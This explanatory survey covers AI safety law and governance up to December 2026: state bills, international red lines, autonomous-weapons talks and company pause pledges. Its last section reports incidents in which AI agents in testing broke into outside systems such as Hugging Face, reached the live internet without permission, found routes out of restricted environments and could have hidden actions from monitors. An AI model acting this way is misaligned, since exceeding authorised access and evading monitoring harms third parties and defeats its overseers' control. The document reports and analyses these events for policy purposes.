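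California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026) cover those who audit and certify AI systems. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about them, and SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if the model later injured someone. That is a stronger incentive than a $1 million fine, but a developer could still have released an uncertified model.

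### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $300 million training a model, using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its testers find that, with every safeguard on, the model gives a user substantial help towards making a biological weapon, and that the user couldn't have found this help elsewhere. The company wants to release the model next week.

| Law | What the company must do | May it release the model? |
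|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Keep test records and take reasonable care to add safeguards | Not if the remaining risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Keep test records and add appropriate safeguards | Not if the remaining risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| RAISE Act, final text | The same, with a disclosure statement on file | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
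| Illinois SB 315 | Follow its own framework, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |

Under SB 1047, the company's lawyers would probably have told it to wait. They could have argued that the help fell well short of what a terrorist needs to kill large numbers of people, but the company's own test results would have been evidence against that argument.

New York's original clause was a little weaker than it looks when a person uses the model to commit an attack. The harm would count only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack sounds like an unreasonable risk, but the attack would not be probable. A court might have read the clause more broadly, since a bar on helping to make weapons would otherwise rarely apply to weapons that people use.

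Under the three disclosure laws, the company must hold back such a model if its framework requires it, or else change the framework. If the framework requires only "additional mitigations", the company can add some and release the model. In New York, it must publish a summary of the finding. It may redact details for reasons such as public safety or trade secrets, but must explain any redactions as far as those concerns allow. The finding is not a critical safety incident there, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so the 72-hour deadline doesn't apply.

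Publishing may also drive customers away, and if an attack happens, the victims' lawyers will have a document showing that the company knew of the danger. New York's law leaves other legal duties in place, so ordinary negligence law still applies. These risks might be enough to stop the release of a moderately dangerous product, but they are much less reassuring when the harm could be so large that the company could never pay for it.

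### The dispute over removing the bar

People who wanted the bar removed mostly objected that nobody knew what it meant. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* says the original bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks are unreasonable. This slightly overstates the power, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court. But there is no agreed test for how much help with a weapon is too much, and a company could spend $300 million on a model before learning that a judge disagreed with its answer. The disclosure laws are also vague, since they define catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", but their vagueness does less damage because the consequence is having to write a report.

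Companies also wanted the same rules everywhere. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final RAISE Act as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" while there was no federal law. The three statutes are similar, and lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so developers will probably follow one set of procedures nationwide.

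Newsom argued for flexibility, and the final RAISE Act has some. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law. Legislators could use those reports to write a better bar on unsafe release than the one they gave up. For now, the Act gives the office no power to halt a release.

Opponents of the change think it removes the part that mattered. Lapowsky points out that the new language doesn't prevent a company from releasing a model that fails its own safety tests. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, had made a similar complaint in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), calling the veto a forfeited chance to put "responsible guardrails" around AI. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly acknowledged that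 waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

The vagueness objection is strongest for borderline models, and legislators could have kept a narrower ban for the clear cases. For example, a law could forbid release when a developer's own tests put a model above the danger threshold in the developer's framework and the model's safeguards have failed. That rule would need no agreed scientific test and would leave the attorney general little discretion. It would also give companies a reason to set high thresholds and run easy tests, so someone independent would have to check both. Illinois will have auditors from 2028, but they will check whether a company complies with the thresholds it chose.

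## International red lines and the talks on autonomous weapons

A state or national law covers only companies that operate or sell in that state or country. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have therefore asked governments to agree on a short list of "red lines", things that no AI system anywhere may do. Signatories of the best-known appeal include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped design the EU's ban on fake intimate images. Diplomats have been trying for more than a decade to agree on limits for AI weapons that choose their own targets, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to reach an agreement.

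### The Beijing statement and the Seoul commitments

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about catastrophic risks. They proposed five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and said they would add more.

| Line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What an enforcer would still have to decide |
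|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or build a system at least as able, without explicit human approval and help | Whether a person must approve each step or only the project |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase" its power and influence | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much help is substantial, and for whom |
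| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How to detect this |

Several of these red lines are capability bans, including the one on cyberattacks. OpenAI's models may have come close to crossing it when they compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, but that depends on what counts as a serious loss, which has yet to be decided.

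The other four red lines depend on the one on deception, because good results on tests of weapons or cyberattack abilities mean very little if a model can hide those abilities.

The scientists wanted to require developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the state would have had to persuade a court that a model was too dangerous. The Beijing standard would be extremely hard to meet today, because tests can't rule out a dangerous ability and nobody can prove theorems about how a frontier model will behave. Applied strictly, it would therefore limit the most capable models until their developers could make a convincing safety case.

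The scientists also wanted governments to act before such proof was possible. They proposed that countries immediately register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The proposals were not binding, but they showed that prominent scientists in the two leading AI countries could agree on a list.

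Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies thereby accepted that some risks are too high to take, and campaigners often cite the Seoul commitments as evidence that the industry accepts red lines. But each company chooses its own threshold and judges its own precautions, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its promise.

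### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

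The campaign wants any future treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee how countries carry it out. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could write common testing procedures and check compliance itself.

The organisers don't endorse any particular list, which they want scientists and diplomats to work out. They do give examples, some concerning what people do with AI:

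- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing an AI system off as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

The others concern what an AI system does or can do:

- uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
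- deployment of systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization
- systems that nobody can shut down at once if people lose control of them

These rules differ a lot in how much they would demand of a developer. A company could comply with the rule on impersonation by adding a notice that the user is talking to an AI. To comply with the rule on shutdown, it would have to know, before building a system, that the system could never prevent people from switching it off. The Call does not ask for a general ban on superintelligence, which a separate public statement demanded a month later.

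The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is encouraging for the campaign, though "independently" is too strong, because the same campaign convened all the workshops and had already published examples on these subjects. The workshops also agreed only on broad subjects, and two diplomats can both name loss of control as a danger and still disagree about whether an AI system may write the code for its successor.

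### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only binding international treaty on the subject, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Countries began signing the convention in September 2024, a year before the Call. It covers the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction.

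Other agreements are broader but weaker. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation carries no penalties for violations, and several governments that adopted it run extensive surveillance systems.

The campaign had hoped countries would endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026. It held a workshop there but has announced no endorsement. It then wanted the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July, to define red lines, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind governments. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in 2026, and their governments have agreed to keep talking, but neither government has announced a new ban on what AI developers may build.

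The campaign also described a more modest goal for the end of 2026. The General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch negotiations with a joint statement. Either would only start work on a treaty. Even this looks unlikely now, although the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet in the United States on 14 and 15 December.

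Missing the deadline is weak evidence that red lines are impossible, because fifteen months is very short for a treaty. The campaigners probably chose the date because they thought the danger was close. But missing it does mean that, for now, the limits on the most dangerous capabilities are the ones that individual governments and companies have set.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Schwab and her co-authors asked whether negotiators could build a treaty out of existing national rules. They studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They call these jurisdictions middle powers, meaning places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use or sell AI.

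Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and pending bills for rules on general-purpose AI. They used the same search terms everywhere and read the original texts, not summaries. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

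The researchers found 127 prohibitions. Ninety ban a use, 24 ban a capability, and 13 ban a harmful outcome whatever the system's design. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans. Only one prohibition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities.

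Schwab and colleagues point out that this is a poor match for the international debate, which is mostly about capabilities that an inspector could test for before release. Eight of the EU AI Act's bans, on practices such as scraping facial images, fall outside the campaign's six subjects, although they are part of the largest set of binding AI prohibitions in the study.

Governments that address the same danger describe it differently, as their approaches to loss of control show. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions. The EU's voluntary code commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions. A company could satisfy any one of these and fail the others. None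 of the 127 prohibitions defines the capability level at which it takes effect.

Enforcement is also weak. More than half of the 127 prohibitions don't specify any way of detecting a violation. Of the rest, most rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only 14% (about eight) name an outside monitor. Absolute prohibitions are the least likely to specify a means of detection, and 27 of the 39 name none. Many of these are in criminal codes or ethics charters, which depend on someone complaining.

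The researchers conclude that negotiators would have little national practice to draw on where the potential harm is greatest. This is partly because a government with no frontier developer in its territory can't easily test a model before release, so it regulates what its own people and businesses do with AI. But California and New York were much better placed to restrict releases, and both dropped their attempts to do so.

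The counts also include guidelines and unpassed bills, and a ban split across several sections of a law can be counted more than once. The study left out defence and national security, so it can't show how these governments treat autonomous weapons. One of its authors works for The Future Society, which helps run the Global Call, although the mismatch the study found doesn't help the campaign.

### Using incidents to update the lines

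A fixed list of prohibitions could soon be out of date, so the campaigners propose combining it with a system for collecting reports of accidents and near misses. They developed this idea at a workshop in London on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks should never be acceptable. The experts came from governments, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies.

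The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on the workshop, describes how governments would share reports of serious incidents across borders. A cluster of similar incidents could show that developers were approaching a red line, that a red line was in the wrong place, or that a new one was needed. The list would then change with experience, as adaptive regulation does, but each prohibition would stay absolute until governments changed it.

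Such a system could use incident reports like those published in 2026. In July, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The Institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Regulators could use the details to replace a vague line such as "no autonomous cyberattacks" with a rule about what an agent under test may connect to.

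This would work well for harms that start small, but much less well for the sudden, irreversible harms that led people to propose red lines. Near misses might give a warning, but only if companies have to report them. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the middle-power study have no reporting duty of their own, even for serious AI incidents. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model providers to report such incidents. California also exempts some kinds of near miss from reporting.

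Updating the red lines could also weaken them, because companies will cite a few years without reported incidents as proof that a prohibition was unnecessary and ask governments to remove it. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after a similar period, and was probably right to. With AI, a lack of reported incidents could mean that the danger was imaginary, that the prohibition was working, or that nobody was reporting incidents.

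### Weapons to ban and weapons to restrict

The negotiations on autonomous weapons are the most advanced attempt to turn an AI red line into international law. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose remote pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons use simple sensors and no AI.

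Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some of these weapons and restrict the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body associated with the Geneva Conventions, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, and any that directly target people. It has suggested limiting what other autonomous weapons may attack, how long they may operate, and over how large an area. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position.

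The ICRC's proposal would probably allow, with restrictions, a gun on a warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The gun selects and attacks targets by itself, but it aims at objects, far from civilians, and sailors can switch it off. A swarm of small drones sent over a town to kill anyone carrying a rifle, who might be a farmer or a police officer, would be illegal because it targets people.

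Governments disagree about how many autonomous weapons to ban. A cautious government could agree to ban only those that can't be used in line with international humanitarian law, the existing law of war. This law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Such a ban would add little except clarity, and a government could defend the drone swarm by arguing that the swarm's software recognizes fighters accurately. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds rejects that argument. She told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

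This disagreement resembles the one over dangerous AI models. Passing a good enough safety test should eventually end the ban on autonomous weapons if the objection is that they make mistakes, but it can't if the objection is moral.

### Three years of elements and a two-year extension

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 that 128 countries have ratified. It has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want another on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to develop "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the instrument would be binding.

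The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their report describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgment and control, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the text good enough to start negotiations but blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. The final version no longer refers to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It covers only humanitarian law, not international law in general.

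The experts also removed references to design and development. A rule on development could require a manufacturer to show that a weapon was controllable before any army bought it, whereas a rule on use falls mainly on the commander in the field, who may know very little about the software. So even for a physical product, governments have moved from restricting what people build towards restricting what they do with it.

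By September, 76 countries supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, about 55% of its members. A majority is not enough to adopt a decision, because the Convention works by consensus and any one member can block it.

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Convention's members then met in Geneva for a week in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. On the first day, Russia delayed the meeting by objecting to its agenda. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, as KPBS reported.

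Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

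Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. Her view has some basis, because the members have now agreed to write an instrument, whereas the previous mandate covered only its elements. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

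Until there is a treaty, armies can keep developing these weapons under existing humanitarian law. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used to a limited extent in conflict zones (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Some are cheap enough for criminal groups to buy or build. Delay therefore favours the countries and companies that want no rules, and the consensus rule allows those countries to prolong it.

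A serious argument for the consensus rule is that a treaty matters more if the countries that make the weapons join it. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the Convention, where a majority is enough. Countries did this with landmines in 1997, and the Global Call cites the resulting Mine Ban Treaty as proof that smaller countries can act without the great powers. The treaty made landmines much less acceptable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five members that border Russia decided to leave.

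That route is less promising for frontier AI. Dozens of countries could lay landmines, so a treaty among most of them removed many mines. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. A treaty without those two countries could restrict what companies sell to its members, which might matter commercially, but it couldn't stop companies in either country from building a dangerous system.

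### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches

The United States and China have agreed on one red line. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia was not part of either statement.

These are political commitments with no inspections, and probably neither president wanted to hand over launch decisions to a machine. The agreement required little sacrifice, as did Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research in 1990. Such a limit can still be useful if governments are later tempted to break it. For example, a frightened government may one day think an early-warning system that reacts in seconds is safer than a president who needs ten minutes.

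The commitment is also narrower than it seems, because it covers only the decision to launch. The Global Call's version would also keep AI out of other critical command decisions. Participants in the London workshop worried that AI analysis could leave so little time for a decision that human oversight would mean very little. Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack, recommends a response and gives the president four minutes to agree. This would comply with the 2024 statement because a human still makes the decision, but the president would have almost no means of checking whether the system was right.

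### Too vague or too narrow

Critics of red lines expect negotiators who need everyone's agreement to choose either words that each government interprets in its own way or a ban so narrow that nobody minds it. The phrase "meaningful human control," for example, could mean almost anything. The London participants acknowledged that it would always be difficult to verify whether a human operator was thinking about a decision or just approving whatever the machine suggested. They also noted that AI systems already help to build their successors, so any threshold for forbidden self-improvement will look arbitrary. The nuclear commitment is fairly clear but narrow, covering one decision that no government is known to have delegated.

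The campaigners reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise at first. Experts and diplomats can define the thresholds later, and independent evaluators can test models against them before release. The campaigners also see narrowness as an advantage, because rival governments are most likely to agree on the few disasters they all want to avoid, and they can extend the list once it exists.

Arms control offers some support for this. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so the ban covers new poisons too. It also lists specific chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Members can update the lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents. Inspectors under the treaty have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. An AI treaty could similarly combine a broad ban on helping to make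 weapons of mass destruction with a list of tests that members revise every year.

The comparison is weakest on inspection. A chemical weapons inspector can weigh a stockpile and watch it burn, but an AI inspector has to find out what a model can do, and the model may behave differently during a test. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release, but only when developers let them. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of getting days for work that needs weeks. None of the rules in the twenty jurisdictions requires developers to give evaluators access.

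The talks in Geneva also give some reason to doubt that a narrow agreement will grow. After three years, the experts' text covered less than many governments had supported, and the countries that narrowed it will have the same veto in 2028.

Most of the London participants seem to have reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. Although it helped launch the campaign for an international agreement, The Future Society reports broad agreement at the workshop that waiting for an ambitious treaty was not the most practical course. Participants preferred to put red lines into government purchasing rules, financing conditions and the regulation of particular industries. They also wanted regulators to check whether AI companies keep to the limits in their own safety policies, which requires no new treaty but depends on what the companies have promised.

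## Companies' own commitments to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training a model if it became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar rule within a few months. No law required either promise, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. That summer both companies paused some training anyway, after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

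### How an if-then commitment works

A company that makes an if-then commitment names a dangerous ability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company adds specified safeguards or stops. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into levels loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2.

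A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether a model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher bar than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the FRONTIER Act.

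Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model. It could release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously useful help from it and failed.

Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) had quadrupled. It expected the real danger to begin only at about six times the compute at which the tests would trigger. If a model fell just short of triggering them, Anthropic would test it again by the time its effective compute had quadrupled, which left some margin before the expected danger.

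If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed that level, executives would restrict access to it and decide whether to delete it.

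Anthropic promised to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures we have implemented". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

Much like biologists in 1976, Anthropic could lift its pause once it had built better containment. But Anthropic alone judged whether it had met that condition, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. It had to publish any change before acting on it. The policy also allowed much looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a system likely to cause a global catastrophe.

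According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would test its models at least every time effective compute doubled. It would score them from low to critical on dangers such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, both with and without safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", and the company would stop developing any model that scored "critical" even with safeguards in place.

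OpenAI could release a model with very dangerous abilities if it thought its filters were good enough, because only the score with safeguards counted. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi was glad that the framework existed but thought the critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it would work only if the company honoured its spirit and didn't game the metrics. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on which safeguards future models will need and how the company will confirm that they are sufficient.

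### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge

Anthropic had trouble with its own rules from the start. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year. More seriously, it did not design its tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin. Existing methods couldn't predict that margin with any confidence. The company thought this posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

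In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for level 3, so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. That same month it put level 3 safeguards into use for the first time. Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

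On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the company dropped its pledge to pause.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later levels would need. The research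 organisation RAND describes security against the most capable governments' hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" when explaining its new policy to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy itself, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

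Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the danger that rivals already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must approve it. The 2023 policy ruled out a version of this argument. In a footnote about avoiding a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

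Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay, which concern models that could make two years of AI progress happen in one. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a rival's progress can end the delay even if nobody has made the model safer. Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

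Neither promise commits Anthropic to a delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them has poor safeguards, which is when people worry most about a race. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free, as any company is, to pause whenever it sees fit.

In return, Anthropic agreed to disclose more. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and must get an outside review in certain circumstances. It also sets public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. New York legislators similarly gave up a ban on unsafe releases but kept the documentation requirements.

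In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic does deserve some credit for changing the policy openly. It had considered keeping the pledge but defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have been harder for outsiders to spot.

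*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its own framework. But it probably couldn't have enforced the pause pledge, because Anthropic deals with these laws in a separate compliance document.

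### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Anthropic then reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) mentions similar failures involving models from Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised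 activity by its agents.

The companies' first pauses came in August. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Of the 2026 pauses, this one came closest to the if-then design, because OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, also describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

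Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. In a 31 August post, the company said it had halted outside cyber tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at its critical level for cyberattacks, the first model it had put there, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The 2023 rule barred further development of any model that was still critical with its safeguards on. OpenAI can argue that restricting Astra lowered the risk, so the release may have been consistent with that rule, but OpenAI itself judged how much its safeguards had reduced the risk.

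On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the live internet without permission and sent questions to another company's chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The safety case OpenAI relied on for this work also assumed that the company's monitoring would detect any such access.

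The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which left staff unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI abandoned that run for good. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services continued as normal. OpenAI's report attributes the pause to the incident on 20 September, although the headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to a different set of incidents. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal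 tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and concern about Astra's abilities | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' access to outside systems during tests | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
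| OpenAI, September | An agent's access to the internet during training | All other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |

Each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. Before ending the September pause, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and to do more red teaming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown ways to do so. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

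OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, the public apparently had no confirmation that the pause had ended. OpenAI said that tests found no way of getting online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), which does not rule out more difficult routes.

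On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had done earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

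### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

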